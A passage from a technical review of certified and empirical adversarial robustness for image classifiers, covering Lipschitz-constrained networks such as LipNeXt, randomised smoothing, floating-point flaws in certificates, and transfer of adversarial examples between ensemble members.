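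A newer approach limits the updates to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The optimiser Muon, which has become popular for training large models, takes the update matrix that gradient descent with momentum would use and sets all its singular values to about 1. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* that, with weight decay λ, this also limits each layer's spectral norm to the larger of its starting value and about 1/λ. They used λ = 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, so the limit is about 2,000 per layer, which is far too high for a useful certificate. They acknowledge that Muon does not always produce smaller weight norms than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser.

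Their experiments include attacks in norms absent from training. The table shows networks trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and then attacked in three norms. The attack budgets are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| Network | Optimiser | ℓ∞ (in training) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | SGD | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% |
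| PreActResNet-18 | Muon | 43.86% | 58.58% | 10.16% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | SGD | 44.11% | 57.73% | 7.95% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Muon | 46.71% | 58.11% | 4.88% |
| ViT-B | SGD | 30.97% | 50.42% | 32.59% |
| ViT-B | Muon | 30.36% | 47.20% | 28.00% |

Muon has no consistent effect on robustness to attacks in norms not used in training. On WideResNet-34-10, it improved accuracy under the trained attack by 2.6 points but lowered accuracy under ℓ1 attacks from 7.95% to 4.88%. It also did not prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines late in training. A larger WideResNet, trained with Muon on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, had 47.68% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks at its best checkpoint but only 11.10% at the end of training. On ImageNet, SGD did better than Muon in all three norms, though Yan and colleagues tested only 2,000 images and think Muon needed more tuning.

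## Networks built to a fixed Lipschitz bound

In ordinary networks, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is so loose that the certified radius is nearly useless. Designers can instead give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which keeps the product bound at most 1 however training changes the weights. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2, but the network has to produce large margins without amplifying differences between inputs.

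### Why capping the largest singular value wastes capacity

Suppose an image lies at distance r from the nearest point where the network changes its prediction. The margin is zero there and, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, can grow by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the margin at the image is at most √2·r. If it does grow that fast, the certified radius equals the true distance r. If it grows half as fast, the certified radius is only r/2, although the image is just as hard to attack. A certified radius close to the true distance therefore requires a network whose margin grows nearly as fast as the bound allows.

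Capping each layer's largest singular value at 1 keeps the network's Lipschitz bound at 1, but the network's actual slopes may be far below that bound because smaller singular values still shrink some differences between images at every layer. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transposes of the same matrices, so the gradients shrink too and the early layers learn slowly.

An orthogonal matrix has singular values that all equal 1, so it rotates or reflects its input, and the gradient during backpropagation, without changing their lengths. For a stack of such matrices, the product bound is exact. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, but Luo and colleagues show that if its weight matrix satisfies WWᵀ = I, it preserves length in all the others.

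### Building orthogonal layers

An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so training needs a way to restore it. Parseval networks add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which pulls the matrix towards orthogonality but need not get it there. The Björck method repeats a correction:

W ← W · ( I + ½(I − WᵀW) )

This changes each singular value s to s·(1.5 − 0.5·s²). The example matrix from the previous section had singular values of 1 and 0.33 after spectral normalisation. Björck's correction leaves the 1 unchanged and raises the 0.33 to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and then 0.999.

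Training can also adjust an unconstrained matrix V and compute an orthogonal one from it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which reverses every direction that V's columns span and leaves the directions at right angles to them unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), for instance, W swaps the two input numbers and flips their signs.

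Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal kernel does not give an orthogonal convolution. Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and make each matrix orthogonal. Some earlier methods only approximate an orthogonal convolution, and an approximation that stretches its input even slightly makes the certificates invalid. One of these methods, LOT, produced a non-orthogonal layer when Lai and colleagues started it from a standard random initialisation.

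It is less clear how much the construction itself matters. Lai and colleagues swapped seven kinds of convolution into one CIFAR-10 network and trained it with extra generated images. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Their own orthogonal layer scored highest, but ordinary convolutions with a penalty on the Lipschitz bound reached 78.1%. A possible reason, cited by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) in *LipNeXt*, is that several designs that only limit the largest singular value become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. A loss that rewards large margins may push a network towards the steepest slope its bound allows, even if the design does not require it.

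### Activations that preserve length

ReLU blocks the gradient wherever it replaces a negative number with zero. If each ReLU removed half of the gradient's squared length, ten in a row would leave 1/32 of its length. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore prefer GroupSort, usually with groups of two (called MaxMin or MinMax). GroupSort only changes the order of the numbers, so it preserves the length of both the vector and the gradient.

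### Losses that reward certified margins

A fixed Lipschitz constant guarantees little robustness if the margins stay small, so the loss has to favour larger margins. Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku and colleagues, does this by adding √2·c·L to every wrong class's score, where c is the target radius. L was a loose bound in their networks, which made the required margin much larger than necessary. With L fixed at 1, the added term is a constant, 0.2 for a radius of 36/255.

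Leino and colleagues proposed a variant called GloRo in 2021. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the network gets an extra class, ⊥, with the score

F⊥ = (highest score of any other class) + √2·L·ε

If the top class scores 1.0 and the runner-up 0.7, then at ε = 36/255 the extra class ⊥ scores 0.9. This is below the top score, so the prediction is certified. If the runner-up scores 0.9 instead, ⊥ has the highest score, 1.1, and the prediction is not certified. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes including ⊥, which is never the correct label, so the loss falls when the network makes correct predictions that it can also certify.

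The factor √2 can be larger than necessary. Let w_i and w_j be the last layer's weights for two classes. The gap between the two scores can change no faster than the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms times ‖w_i − w_j‖, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) explain in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. For weight vectors of length 1 at right angles, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is √2. At an angle of 60 degrees it is 1, which makes the certified radius 41% larger.

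Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network can't give every image a large margin, because its small constant limits how well it can fit the data. Their loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have a large margin. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class after subtracting an offset from that class's score. With β = 1, the loss on an image with p = 0.9 shrinks to a tenth, and the loss on an image with p = 0.4 to six tenths. On CIFAR-100 this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284, partly by reducing the largest radii. On CIFAR-10 their bigger network, BRONet-L, gained 0.4 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and lost 0.5 points at 108/255.

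### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, combines these ideas in a network that scales to two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of computing an orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one in every layer and at every step. They start with orthogonal matrices and use only updates that keep them orthogonal:

X ← X · exp(Δ)

Here Δ comes from the gradient and is skew-symmetric, so transposing it changes only its sign. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal. In two dimensions, a Δ with entries −a and a off the diagonal produces a rotation by the angle a, so training rotates the weights instead of adding to them.

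Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but updates to large networks are small, and for a small Δ the first few terms of the series I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + … are enough. Hu and colleagues stop at the Δ² term if the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, and keep more terms for larger updates. In the two-dimensional case, stopping there stretches the matrix by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4). The largest update that qualifies gives an error of about two parts in ten million, and 10,000 such updates would add up to 0.2%, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

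The network also needs to combine information from neighbouring positions in the image, a job that convolutions usually do. LipNeXt moves some of its channels by one position and leaves the rest where they are. A sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and values that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one. Each block computes

Z = β-Abs( M · Rᵀ · S( R · (X + p) ) + b )

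S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position, b is a bias, and p is a learned number for each position. R keeps the shift from always acting on the same channels. Without any shift, accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

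Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A kernel of (½, ½), for example, keeps uniform areas but erases fine stripes. The published proof has a gap, and the theorem fails on very small images. On a strip three pixels wide, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. The theorem holds for a k × k kernel when the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high. The gap doesn't affect the certificates, because a shift always preserves length.

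The activation β-Abs takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. At β = 0.5 it can do everything that sorting in pairs can. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−2, 4)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1), the original pair in descending order. The orthogonal matrices around the activation can learn these rotations. LipNeXt uses β = 0.75, which worked slightly better than 0.5 or 1.

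The final pooling step reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values, an operation with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Ordinary averaging over an 8 × 8 grid has a constant of 1/8, so it would lose most of the slope that the earlier layers had preserved.

### Clean and certified accuracy

The table compares two sizes of LipNeXt with Lai and colleagues' BRONet and with three earlier designs (AOL, SLL and Sandwich) that did best at the largest budget. All budgets are in the ℓ2 norm, and none of the training data includes generated images.

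| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Unchanged images | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 236M | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
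| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

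BRONet is most fairly compared with the smaller LipNeXt, which has a similar number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, this LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at the smallest perturbation budget and 3.4 points higher at the largest, and the two are about equally accurate on unchanged images. AOL still certifies more images at 108/255, but misclassifies far more unchanged ones.

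Making LipNeXt four times larger raised accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Generated training images largely removed it.

| Dataset, with generated images | Network | Parameters | Unchanged images | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
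|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

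Extra training data improves certified accuracy more than the new LipNeXt architecture does. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, extra data added 12.0 points to BRONet's certified accuracy, while the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 1.3 points with more than seven times as many parameters. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much data.

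For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for budgets of 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unchanged (trained for 36/255) | Certified, 36/255 | Unchanged (trained for 1) | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
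| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The abstract claims a gain of up to 8% at ε = 1, from 14.2% to 22.4%. This compares a network of two billion parameters with one of 51 million, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the design. At 36/255, the larger network beats BRONet by 3.6 points, but by only half a point when BRONet trains on generated images. With those images, BRONet also certifies 30.3% at 72/255 and 21.6% at 108/255, budgets for which Hu and colleagues give no ImageNet results.

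LipNeXt benefits from size, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks mostly did not. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width did not help. LipNeXt's results appear to be the best published for a Lipschitz network as of October 2026.

### Certified accuracy and robust accuracy

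These figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under an attack such as AutoAttack is an upper bound, and the gap can be large. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a dense ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 with the method of Leino and colleagues. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.141 (36/255), the certificate covered 46.1% of test images, and attacks changed the prediction on at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% had neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example. Certified accuracy was 36.0%, lower than the share of images certified, because some certified predictions were wrong.

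A network with 60% certified accuracy may therefore be more robust than one with 65% accuracy under attack. The comparison is even harder when the budgets differ, as they do for most adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, about four times the largest CIFAR-10 budget in the tables.

### Randomised smoothing

The other leading kind of ℓ2 certificate, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), comes from randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If the top label would win a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is

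(σ/2) · ( Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. After the transformation Ψ⁻¹, each vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever network does the classifying.

Smoothing therefore works with any classifier, including those with no useful Lipschitz bound. However, nobody can compute the exact vote shares, and estimating them takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image, while a Lipschitz network needs only one pass. The estimate also leaves a small chance of a false certificate, typically below 0.1%, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses. They chose ε = 1 on ImageNet because smoothing papers often use it, but they report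 no smoothing results at that budget, so their paper does not show which method certifies more images.

### What a certificate covers

A sound certificate covers three of the five ways in which an attack can be unseen: it may use a new source model, use a new algorithm or be designed around the defence. The certificate covers these attacks only within its ℓ2 radius.

The certificate also works on an image that may already have been attacked. If the network certifies the image it receives for a radius of ε, and the attacker changed the original by at most ε, then the network must give the original the same label. That label may still be wrong, but the attack did not change it.

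The guarantee does not extend beyond the radius. Within an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 108 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by just under two steps each. The radius also covers any ℓ1 change of up to 108/255, because the ℓ2 length of a change is never greater than its ℓ1 length. Rotating an image or moving it sideways by one pixel usually changes it by much more than the radius, even though it looks almost the same to a person.

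The network may still classify such images correctly, but the only way to know is to measure it. Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under actual attacks, under ℓ∞ or ℓ1 budgets, or under everyday corruptions such as blur. For larger budgets they report only certificates, which cover steadily fewer images as the budget grows.

### Errors in the certificates themselves

The guarantee is proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the software that issues certificates can have bugs. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the code that Leino and colleagues had released. They took an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This barely affects the network's true Lipschitz constant, but it led the code to compute a far smaller one. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%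 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified images.

Certified radii are also too large if power iteration stops early and underestimates the spectral norms. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, which makes the largest singular value dominate, and then takes the corresponding root of the result's Frobenius norm. For the example matrix, whose spectral norm is 6.7082, the successive estimates are 7.0711, 6.7288 and 6.7083.

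Rounding can invalidate a certificate even when the norms are right. Murray points out that a network running on rounded numbers has no Lipschitz constant, since two inputs can be as close as the number format permits and still have outputs that differ by a rounding step. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for ordinary test images at the usual perturbation budgets.

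Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The additions cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding removes much of the detail. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, but 24 of its 9,549 certified test images had adversarial examples within the certified budget. The same change on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates.

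Murray's method subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin before issuing a certificate. The subtraction lowered certified accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points on five of his six networks when he also measured each network's behaviour at higher precision. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 36.0% to 27.5%.

These results matter for LipNeXt because Hu and colleagues train it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. They don't state what precision they use to compute the certificates. Murray's method can't certify a bfloat16 layer with 256 or more inputs, and LipNeXt's layers have at least 1,024 inputs. However, his analysis is worst-case, and hardware often adds up long sums at higher precision than the inputs have.

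LipNeXt's radii also depend on its matrices being orthogonal to within a tiny error. Each block multiplies by three such matrices, R, Rᵀ and M. If each stretched its input by 0.1%, the bound for 32 blocks would be 1.001⁹⁶, or 1.10, and radii computed with a bound of 1 would be 10% too large. Replacing 1 with the product of upper bounds on the finished matrices' norms would remove this error.

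## What Lipschitz constraints do to transfer between models

A certificate covers one network at a time, but ensemble adversarial training depends on how perturbations transfer between networks. A Lipschitz constraint can also change this transfer. If constrained networks share fewer adversarial examples, the two methods should support each other, but if they share more, the constraint could help an attacker who trains a similar source model. Most of the evidence comes from ensemble defences, which work only if a perturbation that fools one member usually fails on the others.

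### Ensembles whose members fail on different images

Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn the same features, so adding members to an ensemble does little by itself to make it more robust. Several methods make the members differ. ADP diversifies the probabilities they give to wrong classes, and GAL penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues took a different approach in *DVERGE* (2020).

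DVERGE starts with two training images, x and x_s. It changes x_s slightly until one layer of network j responds to it almost as it responds to x. The changed image still looks like x_s to a person. DVERGE then trains every other network i to give it the correct label, y_s:

min over hᵢ of E [ Σ over j ≠ i of L(hᵢ(x̃ⱼ), y_s) ]

Here hᵢ is network i and x̃ⱼ is the image that DVERGE changed to mislead network j. Network i therefore learns to avoid the features that misled network j. The original loss also had a term for unchanged images, but DVERGE leaves it out in practice, as *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) explains. As in ensemble adversarial training, each network learns from perturbations crafted on others, but DVERGE trains the source networks at the same time and keeps them all in the finished defence.

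*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the DVERGE paper's comparison of these methods. The transfer attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and the white-box attacks 0.01.

| Training | Transfer attack, 3 members | Transfer attack, 8 members | White-box attack, 3 members | White-box attack, 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| ADP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% |
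| GAL | 39.7% | 22.4% | 11.4% | 37.0% |
| DVERGE | 53.2% | 63.6% | 40.0% | 57.9% |

DVERGE performs best by a wide margin and improves with extra members, but it is slow to train because every member trains on perturbations from all the others. Training took 11 hours with three members and about 50 with eight. Extra members made GAL more robust to the small white-box attack but less robust to the transfer attack, so making the members' gradients less aligned isn't reliable on its own.

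### Why TRS also asks for smoothness

Yang, Li and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this in *TRS* (2021). If two networks have perpendicular loss gradients of equal length, an attacker can step at 45 degrees to both and still get 71% of the full effect on each network. Only gradients that point in opposite directions rule this out. Gradients also describe the loss only very close to the image. If they change quickly, two networks with perpendicular gradients at the image may have nearly parallel ones a short distance away.

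The TRS upper bound combines these effects. For an ℓ2 budget ε, the probability that both networks classify an image correctly and the attack then fools both is at most

(R_F + R_G) / ( ℓ_min − ε·B·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − β·ε² )

R_F and R_G are the two networks' average losses on unchanged images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss either network has for a wrong label. B is the largest gradient norm, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. β limits how fast the gradients can change, so a small β means a smooth loss. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

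If R_F + R_G = 0.2, ℓ_min = 4, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 4, the bound is 20% for parallel gradients and 15% for perpendicular ones. With β = 8, it is 68% even for perpendicular gradients, and with β = 10 there is no bound. Dissimilar gradients therefore guarantee little unless the networks are also smooth. TRS adds a penalty to the training loss for every pair of members to encourage both properties.

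Transfer also has a lower bound, which is high when both networks are accurate and have similar gradients, and the attack usually fools the first. With everything else fixed, a smaller β raises this bound. Smoothness thus limits transfer between networks with different gradients but makes it more certain between networks with similar ones.

### Clipped networks share more of their adversarial examples

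Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity*, tested how lowering the Lipschitz constant of every ensemble member affects transfer. They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, clipping each layer's spectral norm to a chosen value. They then attacked each member with 50-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 (about 10/255) and measured how many of the successful adversarial examples also fooled the other members.

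Lower spectral norms made the individual networks more robust but raised the transfer rate between them, both with and without batch normalisation. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that clipping leaves training with fewer possible solutions, so separately trained networks end up more alike.

They support the idea with an inequality. Let x′ be the image after an attack on network F, R the average loss of a network, and L a Lipschitz constant that holds for both networks' losses. Then

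| R_F(x′) − R_G(x′) | ≤ 2·L·ε + | R_F(x) − R_G(x) |

If two models' losses have Lipschitz constant L, an attack with budget ε can change each loss by at most L·ε and widen the gap between them by at most 2·L·ε. If the average losses on unchanged images are 0.20 and 0.25 and ε is 0.1, the gap under attack is at most 2.05 for L = 10 and at most 0.25 for L = 1. Clipped networks must therefore have similar average losses under attack, which could mean that the attack fools both.

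But a small gap could also mean that the attack fools neither model. As L approaches zero, the attack stops changing either loss, so the gap stays small. If F fails on one half of the images and G on the other half, their average losses can also be identical even though no adversarial example transfers. The upper limit also doesn't show how large the gap was before clipping, since two steep networks can behave identically. The inequality is compatible with more transfer, but the case for more transfer depends on the experiments.

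More transfer is useful for some purposes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes a method for removing the influence of chosen training images from a network by training it further on adversarial examples of those images. The method works better when the examples transfer to a network retrained without those images, so the thesis presents the increased transfer from a low Lipschitz constant as a benefit.

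### Two ways of counting transfer

TRS and the clipping experiments seem to disagree about whether constrained networks share fewer adversarial examples, partly because they measure different things. TRS uses a joint probability, the share of all images that both networks classify correctly before the attack and misclassify after it. The clipping experiments use a conditional probability, which excludes images on which the attack failed against the source model.

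Suppose two networks both classify 1,000 images correctly.

| | Attack fools the source | Attack fools both networks | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 900 | 540 | 54% | 60% |
| After clipping | 500 | 400 | 40% | 80% |

The conditional rate rises by 20 points while the joint rate falls by 14. This can happen without the networks becoming more alike. The 400 images that still fool both may be fragile ones that were already among the original 540. Clipping has protected the source on many of the other images, which removes them from the conditional rate's denominator.

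Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues chose the conditional rate so that the networks' accuracy and the strength of the attack on the source would not affect the comparison. It removes the direct effect of both, but it can't correct for this selection of fragile images. The joint rate matters more for an ensemble that decides by majority vote, because the vote fails only when several members are wrong about the same image.

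Clipping limits how steep the network's outputs are, while β in TRS limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes. The function 100x is steep, but its gradient never changes. The function sin(100x)/100 has a slope that never exceeds 1 but swings from 1 to −1 and back within a distance of 0.063. A clipped ReLU network can still have points where its gradient jumps, so it need not be smooth in the TRS sense.

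Clipping should also reduce B, the length of the gradients, which lowers the TRS bound on joint transfer. But if clipping makes the networks' gradients more similar, the increase in S cancels some of that benefit. The two results are therefore compatible, and an ensemble of clipped networks needs some other source of diversity.

### Making corresponding layers orthogonal

LOTOS, the remedy that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues propose, makes the corresponding layers of different networks sensitive to different directions. Unlike the orthogonal layers of certified networks, this condition links two networks. If A and B are the matrices of corresponding layers, and v_A and v_B the directions that each stretches most, the simplest version adds this penalty to the training loss:

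max(0, ‖A·v_B‖ − m) + max(0, ‖B·v_A‖ − m)

If both matrices are diag(1, 0.3), each stretches the first direction most, so each multiplies the other's most-stretched direction by 1. With m = 0.8, each factor exceeds m by 0.2, and the penalty is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If B is diag(0.3, 1) instead, each matrix multiplies the other's most-stretched direction by 0.3, which is below m, so the penalty is zero. Lower values of m reduced transfer further but made the individual networks less accurate and less robust, so most of the experiments used 0.8.

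A large layer stretches many directions, and the penalty covers only one from each network. The paper gives a theorem that, for single-channel convolutions, suppressing the top direction also limits the response to the next ones. The proof assumes that the directions a layer stretches most have neighbouring frequencies, which is not always true. On a long strip of pixels with wrap-around edges, the kernel (½, 0, ½) preserves the length of both a uniform pattern and the finest stripes. Contrary to the theorem, the kernel (½, −½) erases the first kernel's first direction, the uniform pattern, but passes its second, the stripes, at full strength.

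The experiments give better support for the shortcut. Penalising up to 15 directions per layer instead of one lowered the transfer rate by less than one point, and training got worse from 20 directions upwards. Penalising random directions had little effect. Applying the penalty only to the first layer worked nearly as well as applying it to all convolutional layers, so LOTOS can also combine networks of different designs.

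### How much LOTOS adds to clipping

The gains of 6 and 10.7 percentage points reported in the abstract both come from CIFAR-10 ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, under transferred 50-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04. Half of the source models were clipped and half were not. For transfer attacks, the table counts only the adversarial examples that fooled the source model, and gives the share of these that the ensemble withstood. These transfer figures are therefore lower than robust accuracy as other papers measure it.

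| Ensemble and attack | No clipping | Clipping | LOTOS (includes clipping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, transfer | 30.3% | 35.2% | 36.3% |
| TRS training, transfer | 30.8% | 35.9% | 41.5% |
| No batch normalisation, transfer | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| No batch normalisation, white-box PGD | 21.5% | 37.4% | 39.9% |
| No batch normalisation, white-box AutoAttack | 18.9% | 31.5% | 33.3% |

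The 6-point gain compares LOTOS with an ensemble that has no clipping. Clipping alone provides 4.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.1 are close to the variation between runs. LOTOS contributes more to the 10.7-point gain, which compares TRS combined with LOTOS to TRS alone. Clipping accounts for 5.1 of those points and orthogonality for 5.6. On CIFAR-100, the same combination lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 73.3% to 67.2%.

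Clipping also provides most of the gain in white-box accuracy, despite the higher transfer rate between members. The white-box figures are doubtful, because an ordinary ensemble keeps 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack here, while the ordinary ensemble of three in the DVERGE comparison kept only 1.5% at a quarter of the perturbation budget. The networks differ, but the attacks were probably weaker than the stated budget suggests.

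MORA is another white-box attack, designed specifically for ensembles. LOTOS raised accuracy under MORA from 19.7% to 29.2% for DVERGE ensembles and from 10.3% to 14.5% for TRS ensembles, and clipping again accounted for most of the gain. LOTOS with adversarial training reached 49.5% and took about as long to train as DVERGE. Much of that accuracy probably comes from the adversarial training, but Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report no MORA result for adversarial training alone.

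Adding members to an ensemble helped much only with LOTOS. Without batch normalisation, a single clipped network withstood 26.2% of transferred adversarial examples, while ensembles of three and nine withstood 26.4% and 27.5%. Unclipped networks improved about as little, from 16.1% to 17.0%, so clipping can't be the only reason for the small gains. LOTOS ensembles improved from 32.2% with three members to 45.1% with nine.

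In ensembles of the larger ResNet-50, clipping lowered the share of attacks withstood from 27.0% to 23.7%, while LOTOS raised it to 34.8%. Both methods improved average accuracy over 12 kinds of noise, blur and similar everyday corruptions, from 58.0% to 65.9% with clipping and 67.9% with LOTOS. But accuracy on foggy images fell from 77.5% to 64.9% with clipping and 63.3% with LOTOS.

### Attackers can clip their source model too

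Averaging over clipped and unclipped sources obscures the most important result for unseen attacks, so the next table shows the two kinds of source separately for the ensembles without batch normalisation.

| Source model | Unclipped ensemble | Clipped ensemble | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Clipped to 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Clipped to 1.0 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
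| Clipped to 0.8 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |

Clipping doubles the share of adversarial examples that the ensemble withstands when they are crafted on an unclipped source model, but makes almost no difference when the source model is clipped in the same way.

Similarity between clipped networks can't be the whole explanation, because clipped sources also did more damage to the unclipped ensemble. *Defense That Attacks* found the same for adversarially trained sources. Perturbations that fool a robust network may have to change features that many networks use, although selecting fragile images could also contribute to the result here.

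A clipped network might be a useful fixed source of perturbations for training other models, since the perturbations it produces transfer well. Attacks generated on clipped networks might also get past PubDef, because none of its four groups of source models consists of networks with limited spectral norms. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

### Adversarial training and clipping together

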